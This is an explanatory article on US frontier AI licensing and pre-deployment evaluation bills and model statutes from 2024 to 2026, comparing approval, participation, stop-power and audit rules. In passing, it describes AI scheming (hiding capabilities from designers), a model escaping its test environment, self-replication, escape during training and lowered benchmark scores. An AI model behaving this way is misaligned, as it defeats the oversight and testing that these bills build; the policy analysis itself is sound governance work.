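# Frontier AI licensing and pre-deployment evaluation bills and model legislation, 2024 to 2026

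## The proposals and the background to them

Frontier AI licensing and pre-deployment evaluation bills are proposed US laws that would require developers of highly capable AI models to test them, submit them for testing or get permission before releasing them. Members of Congress, advocacy groups and at least one AI company have drafted such laws since 2024. Congress had passed none of the federal bills by early December 2026, though the drafts had become much more specific. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on December 4: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act of Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. They differ on who tests the model and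 whether the developer must wait for approval before releasing it.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and plan a trip, while older AI systems did one job, such as reading postal codes. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Defining a frontier model by comparison with others of its time is awkward in a statute, because the standard changes as models improve and a company needs to know before it starts work whether the statute covers it. Most bills therefore use the model's training compute as a stand-in, which a company can calculate in advance.

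Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and shifts the parameters toward a better prediction. For the usual kind of language model, engineers reckon on about six operations per parameter per token: two to produce the prediction and four to work out the correction. That gives a rule of thumb:

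training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. An inspector could also estimate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the running time.

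Two Senate bills use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. One of them, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 5616), introduced by Senator Mitt Romney, covers models above that threshold and also requires owners to report any data center that can perform 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At its theoretical maximum, a data center of that size would reach the threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, and at 40% of it the job would take about 29 days.

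Drafters should spell out the unit, because "FLOPs" can mean either a total number of floating-point operations or a speed. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of state and foreign rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the training thresholds as operations per second. The thresholds are totals, so a slow computer will also cross them if it runs for long enough.

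### What testers look for, and who tests now

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before people outside the developer can use it. The Romney bill and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) both define "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing a model for anyone to download. Neither bill bans a developer from using a model internally before an outsider has tested it. The SAFE AI Act would ban this. Hashim and colleagues write that its government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment.

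Much of the testing concerns misuse. The Romney bill limits its evaluations to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and compares them with how well a person could create such a threat without the model. A model that helps a novice complete a step that used to require a trained specialist raises the risk, while one that only repeats what is already in a textbook does not. Safeguards also matter, because a model's dangerous knowledge is a smaller problem when its refusals are hard to bypass with prompts.

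S. 2938 also covers the model's own conduct. Its testing program would collect data on loss of control and on "scheming", which the bill defines as behavior by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities. The program would use red teams (testers who attack a system as an adversary would) whose expertise is comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors. The definitions are loose. A model that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers counts as a loss-of-control scenario, so the definition might cover an ordinary malfunction. Only the last of its seven alternatives mentions harm to humanity.

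Later drafts set numerical thresholds for severity. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Anthropic used the same two figures in a draft law it sent to lawmakers in October, The Brussels Times reported in *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026).

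The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does such tests for the federal government. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the department rebranded it in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). CSIS reports that by mid-2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before public release, and an executive order that June added a voluntary framework for giving the government early access. Companies can legally decline to take part, which several of the bills would change. A House draft from June 2026 would establish the center in statute.

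### Four kinds of rule

Most of the proposals use one or more of four kinds of rule. People call several of these kinds "licensing", but their effects differ greatly, especially when the government does nothing.

An approval requirement, or licensing requirement, forbids a company to train or release a model until an authority approves. Similarly, a company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

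A participation requirement bars a developer from releasing a model unless the developer takes part in an evaluation, but it does not make release depend on the results. The National Environmental Policy Act similarly requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a planned dam before building it, but does not stop the agency from building if the effects look bad.

A stop power lets the government block, suspend or restrict a model that would otherwise be lawful to release or use. The Food and Drug Administration has a similar power over food. It can order contaminated bread or spinach off the shelves, even though it does not approve these foods before sale.

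Under an audit requirement, a developer must have an outside body check its safety practices, but release does not depend on the result. Similarly, an accounting firm examines a publicly traded company's books every year, and the company goes on selling its products whatever the firm concludes.

A model that an understaffed agency never reviews can be released under a stop power but not under an approval requirement. The Romney bill creates a stop power, along with a duty to run a government-designed test and hand over the results. It is easy to mistake for licensing because it has a review office, a 90-day review and prison terms of up to ten years for anyone who knowingly deploys a forbidden model. But the office may choose not to open a review, and nothing in the text makes a developer wait for an answer, although the Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation.

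### From the licensing wave of 2023 to the mood of 2025

AI licensing had serious support in Washington in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licenses. Blumenthal and Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and Republican, took up the idea in September in a short legislative framework. It called for an independent oversight body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

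By 2025 the federal government was moving away from AI regulation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and CSIS notes that the word "safety" was disappearing from the names of institutes and summits. Hawley and Blumenthal had also retreated somewhat, and their bill of September 2025 does not require a license. A developer would have to take part in the Energy Department's testing program or pay at least $1 million a day, but a bad result would not keep the model off the market. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing requirements.

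### The proposals and where they stand

The table gives each proposal's main rule. Where a draft falls outside the four kinds, the entry describes it in ordinary words.

| Date | Proposal | Author | Main rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act | Center for AI Policy | Approval requirement | Model legislation |
| December 19, 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616) | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Stop power, after testing by the developer | Defunct |
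| April 2025 | Responsible AI Act | Center for AI Policy | Required testing | Model legislation |
| September 29, 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Participation requirement | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee; not passed |
| 2026 | TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn | Duty of care for chatbots, plus a risk framework | Draft |
| June 4, 2026 | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Audit requirement | Discussion draft; source of the FRONTIER Act |
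| July 2026 | "Kill switch" bill | Lieu, Moran | Stop power (shutdown) | Not passed |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Audit requirement | Referred to House committees; not passed |
| September 2026 | Senate leadership bill | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Duty of care and stop power | Talks stalled in September |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Stop power | Company promised a revision |
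| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Audit requirement and stop power | Under discussion |
| November 19, 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Government testing, binding standards and stop power | Discussion draft |
| December 3, 2026 | MONITOR Act | Schiff | Approval requirement | Newly introduced |

Model legislation is a complete draft statute that people outside a legislature write for lawmakers to adopt or borrow from. The two entries of this type come from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that hoped congressional offices would use "some or all" of its text (*Model Legislation*, 2025).

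The Romney bill followed a framework that four of its five sponsors had sent to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jack Reed, presented the framework as the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks from advanced models. The senators introduced the bill about two weeks before the end of a two-year Congress, when unpassed bills expire, and the policy database AGORA lists it as defunct.

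In the House, one proposal has gone through three versions in six months. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, started with the Great American AI Act, a broad draft that would have preempted, or displaced, state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. It includes audits and incident reporting for the largest developers and a "uniform national standard", in the words of *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill's government licensing requirement applies to the auditors, private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs), as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains in its summary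 of the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Trahan's November revision keeps the IVOs, leaves stronger state laws in place and includes a power to block dangerous models. Obernolte had not formally joined it by December 4, although Trahan said they were still talking.

For a few weeks in September, a Senate bill looked more likely to pass than any of these. It came from the majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee chair, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People who spoke to Gold for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) thought it was the only one with a chance before 2027. The senators published no text at that stage, so the terms come from aides and lobbyists. Stan describes a duty of care that would require companies to design their products with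 the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan also describes a power to block certain unsafe models, which a company could contest in federal court. The commerce secretary might also get the power to request proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), doubted that the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

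Some proposals only touch on the release of frontier models. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft centers on a duty of care that would require chatbot developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users, though MeriTalk reports that it also contains a risk-based framework. Senator John Kennedy planned a "kill switch" bill for September 16, separate from the July bill of Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, senators expected none of this to advance. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. The Act would leave release decisions with the companies.

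Anthropic's October draft includes a power to stop dangerous models, which safety advocates attacked for making such models harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the text.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors first published it as an outline on November 19, while they were still collecting comments on the wording, and a discussion draft was out by December 4. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), described the bill as a floor on which states could build. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release that Targeted News Service carried. MONITOR is the only one of the three current bills with an approval requirement, but Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE the strongest,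 partly because CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain in capability. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once. SAFE is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah.

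## Model statutes and licensing blueprints to draft from

The most detailed model licensing laws were written outside Congress. Their drafters did not need committee votes, so they could specify what a permit would cover and what an applicant would have to show. Several parts of these proposals have since appeared in bills, usually in a milder form.

### From a research paper to a draft agency

The starting point is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and a model's abilities can spread quickly through theft or open publication. They proposed a process for writing safety standards, a duty on developers to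 register and report to the government, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing, the strictest enforcement method they considered, could cover a model's release or go further and cover its development. They thought licensing suited only the riskiest AI work, and warned that it could burden developers of 2023's models more than the danger justified.

Gladstone AI, working under a State Department commission, was less cautious in its action plan of early 2024. It recommended that companies need permission from a new federal agency to train or deploy models above a certain amount of training compute, and that training above a higher limit be illegal. The plan also raised the possibility of banning the publication of powerful models' weights. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the Center for AI Policy presented its own draft statute as the counterpart of the plan's fourth "line of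 effort", though it did not endorse everything in the 284-page plan.

### The Responsible Advanced AI Act of 2024

The center announced the finished bill on April 9, 2024, in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, run by a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving.

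The act sorts AI systems into four tiers of concern, initially based partly on training compute. Developers in the lowest tier have no duties. Developers in the second tier must register their training plans in advance and test their models every month. If a model scores 80% on any designated benchmark, its developer must stop training and report to the agency, because the model now belongs in the "high concern" tier, the first that requires a permit. The agency would have 12 months to define the top tier and 30 months to write rules for deploying models in it.

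A company that wants to build and sell a high-concern model needs four permits: one for the computing hardware, one for the training run, one to possess the weights and one to deploy the model. Each permit is narrow. The hardware permit covers a particular set of machines, so a company that substantially expands its data center has to apply again. The training permit covers only the features the company declared in its application. The deployment permit covers the final version of the model and a particular set of users, so a company with permission to serve 500 university researchers would presumably need a new permit before selling to the public.

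The agency scores each application against a list of factors, which differ by permit:

- For hardware, they include checks on who the customers are, cybersecurity and protection against physical theft.
- For model weights, the agency considers how dangerous the weights are and whether the applicant can keep them from thieves and from anyone without a permit.
- For training, the applicant states the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have, explains why they would be safe, and offers a theory predicting how they will develop. It also needs a compute budget, protection against the model escaping during training, and a plan for what to do if the predictions fail, up to a complete halt.
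- For deployment, the applicant needs evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", or reliably behaves as intended under plausible conditions. The agency also considers how the company would trace the model's use and shut it down, and whether the model could copy itself, speed up AI development or help with bioweapons or hacking.

The agency can attach conditions such as outside audits, limits on computing use and compulsory insurance. The act leaves the passing score to the agency.

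Three officials, called AI Judges in the bill, decide each case with help from private technical evaluators. The agency picks the panel at random, and the panel has 60 days to decide. A company that had to obtain all four permits one after another would wait 240 days if each took the full 60, not counting appeals. The bill also provides for cases where the agency lacks the capacity to meet the deadline. Because applicants need approval, they would have to keep waiting. Developers of specialized systems such as fraud detectors and weather models get a fast track, with a form of less than two pages.

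Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the act would also set up a registry of high-performance AI hardware. Buying, selling or transporting even one covered chip without the right form would be a crime.

Developers face civil liability in addition to the permit requirements. They owe a duty of care and are strictly liable, meaning a victim need not prove carelessness, with an exception for bona fide errors. Liability is joint and several, so if a model's developer and the maker of an app built on it cause harm together, the victim can collect the whole sum from either. Both private parties and the government can sue. A developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misalignment.

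In an emergency, the president could suspend permits and restrict access to hardware for up to a year, or longer if Congress agreed. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) quotes the clauses that most alarmed opponents, including powers to "seize, sequester, or encrypt model weights" and to impose a general moratorium on the use or development of frontier AI.

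### Criticism of the 2024 act

Mowshowitz thought the bill serious and well drafted, and agreed with most of its aims. His main complaint was that, under its scoring system, a company could spend heavily on a training run and still have no way to know whether its application would pass. One of the factors is the applicant's reputation, which an administration could use to refuse Elon Musk or shut out newcomers. But he did not think fixed rules would solve the problem, because a determined company would find ways around them, and rules strict enough to stop it would burden everyone else.

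Mowshowitz also thought the appeals process favored the wrong side. A company that loses before the panel can go to an appeals board, which may look at the case afresh, and then to court. Criminal law gives defendants similar protection because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, but here it would be worse to approve a dangerous model. The bill partly addresses this by giving a second agency official legal standing to challenge a head who is not cautious enough, as Jules Robins, a reader Mowshowitz quotes, noticed.

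The criminal penalties contain a more obvious drafting error. Training a model after the agency has refused a permit is a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, but using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanor punishable by six months to a year. A company that expects a refusal therefore faces a lighter penalty if it never applies. Deliberately lowering a model's benchmark scores to avoid scrutiny is also only a misdemeanor, although the tier system depends on accurate scores.

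The act does not deal convincingly with open models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. By Mowshowitz's count, such a model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment, but the act requires officials to weigh the benefits of open development and to make no automatic decisions. Chilson, by contrast, objected that open-source projects would have to verify and track the identities of all their users. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the center, replied on its behalf in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. His reply does not resolve the objection, because traceability is one of the factors for a deployment permit.

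Green-Lowe had a better reply on emergencies. Chilson had written that the agency's head could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months without the president's approval. Green-Lowe replied that the power would lapse after two months unless the president approved. Mowshowitz defended emergency powers in general, arguing that a president who faced a dangerous AI system would act whether or not a law set limits.

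Mowshowitz did side with Chilson on a clause about Congress's control over the agency. When Congress cancels a federal agency's rule, the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form. Under the act, changing one material threshold or consequence by 20% would make it a different rule. If Congress canceled a rule with a $1 million fine, the agency could arguably reissue it with a $1.2 million fine. Mowshowitz wanted the clause removed. Another clause would stop courts from weakening a stricter rule without clear and convincing evidence that doing so would be safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

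Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. It is uncertain whether a model's weights count as speech. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that export licensing of encryption source code was a prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion before rehearing the case. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how companies might challenge limits on AI models or research under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers prepare for these challenges.

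The 2024 act addresses one of them. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political significance. The act says explicitly that Congress intends the agency to make policy judgments about which safety measures are necessary. A drafter could keep that sentence and drop the clauses that limit review by Congress and the courts.

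### The 2025 act and its private auditors

The center published a successor, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. It keeps the permit but shifts most of the checking to an independent auditor, who would first have to confirm that the developer had adequate safeguards against catastrophic outcomes (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The act exempts narrow AI systems and developers who spend less than $1 billion on training.

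The political reason, Green-Lowe wrote in a 2025 appeal for funds, was that the center wanted a "more Republican-friendly scheme" with less bureaucracy and administrative law. He also argued for audits on practical grounds. Some developers already hired outside evaluators, but the evaluators had little bargaining power because nobody had to hire them. Companies often gave them a preview model that lacked some abilities of the version to be sold, and some evaluations were rushed. If the law required an audit, and an office could block the model when the audit was inadequate, evaluators could insist on proper access.

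He described the office's power as a power to "block" a deployment, while the center's announcement refers to issuing permits. Drafters of a statute have to choose between the two, because only a permit requirement makes the developer wait for the office to act.

Some of the other changes also address complaints about the first act, though the center may not have made them for that reason. The new version would require reports from wholesalers who sell at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter, rather than a form for every chip. The largest data centers would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and know who their customers are. A group of people could sue only if an AI disaster caused them at least $1 billion in tangible damage, although the federal government could also sue on the public's behalf. The emergency provisions include compensation for innocent parties.

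Mowshowitz's worry about official discretion still partly applies, because the office can ask for safeguards beyond those that satisfied the auditor. An experienced political operative he asked to read the 2024 bill objected mainly that it created a new agency, which would need time to hire staff and learn to enforce rules. That objection also still applies, because the 2025 act creates a new agency too, though Green-Lowe called it small and gave it special powers to recruit technical staff.

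Green-Lowe argued for hardware monitoring because the government had no list of the country's data centers, so if it ever decided to pause AI development, it would lose months finding out whom to contact. He argued for liability because a company will always know more than the government about the risks of its own model, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to act on what it knows. The center did not ask for a pause. He wrote that congressional staff responded to that idea with "blank stares" but invited the center back to talk about audits.

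He replied to the objection that testing would help China catch up by saying that a three-week delay was very unlikely to decide the race. The new security rules would also slow the transfer of American technology to China. Three weeks is his assumption about how long a full test takes, and it is much shorter than the 60 days that the 2024 act gave its panels for a single permit. A legislator who uses this argument should therefore also set a testing deadline of about three weeks.

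The Center for AI Policy considered the 2025 act roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity, but it did not ask offices that borrowed only part of the act to credit the Center.

### What a license can attach to

Other blueprints apply licensing at different stages. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, reviews the powers the US government already has. It describes oversight that starts with tracking and licensing the hardware used to make frontier systems, then extends to creating and distributing those systems. A government can act earliest on hardware, since a large collection of chips exists before the model does. But the same chips can run weather simulations, so an official can learn little about the danger from a hardware license alone.

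*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the advocacy group ControlAI and elsewhere, is the most restrictive of these plans. Its purpose is to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. It would require licenses for operators of large data centers and for developers who train powerful models or build new applications that extend those models' abilities. A policy brief from ControlAI applies similar ideas to the United States. It proposes a three-tiered licensing system and a regulator that would license frontier developers and monitor their models before, during and after development. The regulator would prohibit some abilities outright, including unauthorized replication and autonomous self-improvement, so a model with any of them would fail however useful it was.

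| Design | What needs a license | Who decides | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Release, or also development | A government regulator | Compliance with safety standards |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | Training and deployment above a compute limit | A new federal agency | The agency's permission, with a ban above a higher limit |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Hardware, training run, weights and deployment | Panels of three officials in a new agency | A sufficient score on the agency's factors |
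| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Data centers, training runs and some applications | A national AI regulator | Limits meant to prevent superintelligence |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | Deployment | A new federal office | A private audit that satisfies the office |

### The comparison with drug approval

People often describe plans like these as "an FDA for AI". A drug company needs the Food and Drug Administration's clearance to begin trials on people, runs trials of increasing size, and then applies to sell the drug for a particular use. The 2024 act similarly requires one permit before training and another before deployment to particular users.

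In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, examine whether FDA-style approval regulation would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments plus a government license that depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple copy of it would fit frontier AI badly.

One difficulty is defining the product, because a language model can get new training, tools and instructions after release, any of which may change what it can do. A pill's chemical composition stays the same after its trial. The 2024 act has this problem with its training permit, which covers declared "features". Mowshowitz could not tell whether a new button in the chat window would count as one.

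The harms are also harder to measure. A trial with 3,000 patients can show that a drug damages the liver in about one patient in 100, but no comparable experiment can estimate the probability that a model will help someone start an epidemic. Carpenter and Ezell stress that nobody can reliably quantify the risk of some AI harms. These harms can also spread beyond the user, whereas a bad drug mainly injures the people who take it. Responsibility for an AI system may be divided among a developer, a cloud company and the maker of an app. Joint and several liability helps a victim collect damages, but it does not settle which of the three should apply for a license.

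Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval for AI. They expected better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to make it more workable. Their objections apply more strongly to a single yes-or-no decision on the day of release than to the center's requirement of a new permit after a substantial change.

*Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same for its most powerful AI models. Cars are a poor precedent for licensing because American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. The regulator can force a recall afterward, which is closer to a stop power than to a license. Third Way would give the vetting to CAISI, whose $15 million budget it considers too small, or to independent verification organizations. "Mandatory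 vetting" can mean a participation requirement or an approval requirement, so a drafter who uses the phrase still has to decide what happens to a model that does badly.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had blueprints of their own, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that published a framework that August. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* would build on voluntary testing with CAISI and on the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified the preemption of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. A legislature that enacted preemption first would displace state rules before it had a working federal system.

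Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published one modeled on aviation, with a testing regime in which the government could block a release. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The comparison suggests that developers would need approval before a release, but the company's October draft gives the government the power to stop one.

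### What the bills kept and what they dropped

Of the federal bills, only MONITOR requires approval, and none adopts all four permits from the 2024 act. Sponsors have also given the work to existing departments such as Commerce and Energy instead of a standalone agency, much as the political operative whom Mowshowitz consulted had advised.

Private auditors fared better. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations do similar work to the auditors in the 2025 act. Trahan added blocking power to the bill in November, which brings it close to Green-Lowe's description of his own bill, except that it does not include the permit.

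Emergency powers also survived, but sponsors aimed them at particular models. Even the July FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by the policy service PRIA. Violating an emergency order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, while the 2024 act's felony sentences start at ten years. Under the Lieu and Moran bill, regulators could slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or order a complete shutdown, depending on the threat, according to Lieu's office in *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. A company that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day. Neither description mentions an industry-wide moratorium like the 2024 act's.

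Hardware monitoring also partly returned in the Romney bill's data-center reports, and the duty of care partly returned in the Senate leaders' talks of September 2026. Green-Lowe had criticized the Romney bill for ignoring the danger that a model might not share human values. S. 2938 later addressed that danger.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the center. Green-Lowe wrote that three congressional offices had accepted the center's edits to their AI bills, such as changes to strengthen a safety office or keep its officials financially independent. He did not name the congressional offices, and none of those bills passed.

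## Choosing what must happen before a model may be released

Most sponsors in Congress dropped the permits in the 2024 model act and had to decide what else a developer should do before releasing a model. MONITOR requires an official's consent. S. 2938 requires participation in a testing program, the July version of the FRONTIER Act requires a published report, and SAFE requires government tests against federal standards. These differences matter most when an agency runs late, a test finds something dangerous, or a model gets out of its test environment, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026.

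### Waiting for consent

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer may not release an advanced model until the regulator approves it. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime, in which independent verification organizations do the testing. In September, the bill's sponsor had already praised the idea of independent monitors who would work inside AI companies and report on risks, and wanted a law to require them at every company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

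If a developer needs an agency's approval to release a model, an unfinished review blocks the release just as a refusal would. Suppose the regulator can finish 12 reviews a year and companies submit 20 models a year. Eight models will be waiting at the end of the first year and 16 at the end of the second, even if all of them are harmless. Lawmakers could clear the backlog by letting a developer release its model once a deadline passes, but then eight models a year would reach the public without a finished review.

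In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a federal framework built around a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

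A drafter could make the consequence of a missed deadline depend on the model. A small update to an approved model might be released when the deadline passes, while a model much more capable than any approved before would have to wait. The Romney bill of 2024 avoids the problem more crudely, because its review does not delay a release.

### Taking part without having to pass

S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, lets developers deploy a model only if they take part in the Energy Department's testing program. Under the bill, the department can request the model's code, training data, weights, the software that runs it, and details of its architecture and training. A developer that refuses breaks the law even if it never releases the model.

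The department then tests the model, partly in classified settings, and gives the developer a formal report on the risks. It also recommends ways to contain the model and reduce the dangers, but the bill does not require the developer to adopt them. The program's stated purpose is to give Congress data for later regulation, and it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill does not say when a developer has done enough to count as participating. It tells the department to "offer" testing, which suggests that a developer may release its model once it has joined the program and answered the department's requests. But the department could argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are over. It could then delay a release for months by testing slowly, although it has no power to refuse one. A definition of participation and a testing deadline would settle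 the matter.

The deployment ban should also begin when the program opens. The department has 90 days after enactment to set up the program, but the ban has no start date of its own, so a company that released a model on day 30 might break the law by failing to join a program that did not exist.

A third problem is that the definition of "deploy" covers any access a developer provides outside its own custody. A company that lets an outside security firm test a model on the firm's own computers may already have deployed it. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. S. 2938 could include the same exception, since its drafters presumably did not want to discourage outside testing.

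### Reports and audits under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act leaves the release decision with the company but tries to let others see how the company reached it. According to the July text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a large developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

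Representative Scott Peters, who supported the bill, praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. The standards govern what a company's framework must contain but do not set a level of danger at which a model must be kept off the market. Hashim and colleagues note that Trahan's revision has no binding federal safety standards either.

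To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, a large developer must also register by filing a statement that names its owners and contacts and paying a fee. This resembles a license, but the text gives the department no power to reject a developer that has filed and paid.

The developer must publish a report with its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Officials may therefore first read about the risks on the day of release. Requiring the report 30 days before release would give the Commerce Secretary time to act without making the developer wait for permission.

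The largest developers must also hire an independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months. The timetable after each report is tight:

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the organization how it has carried out the recommended corrections or intends to.
2. Within another seven days, the organization gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Commerce Department the main findings and the opinion.

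None of these steps delays a release. A company can release a model in March even if the next report is due in June. It can be fined for not filing its response, but the bill sets no penalty for a response that the organization considers inadequate. The department has yet to write its rules for these organizations, which would have to address when corrections are mandatory, so the bill's strength depends partly on those rules.

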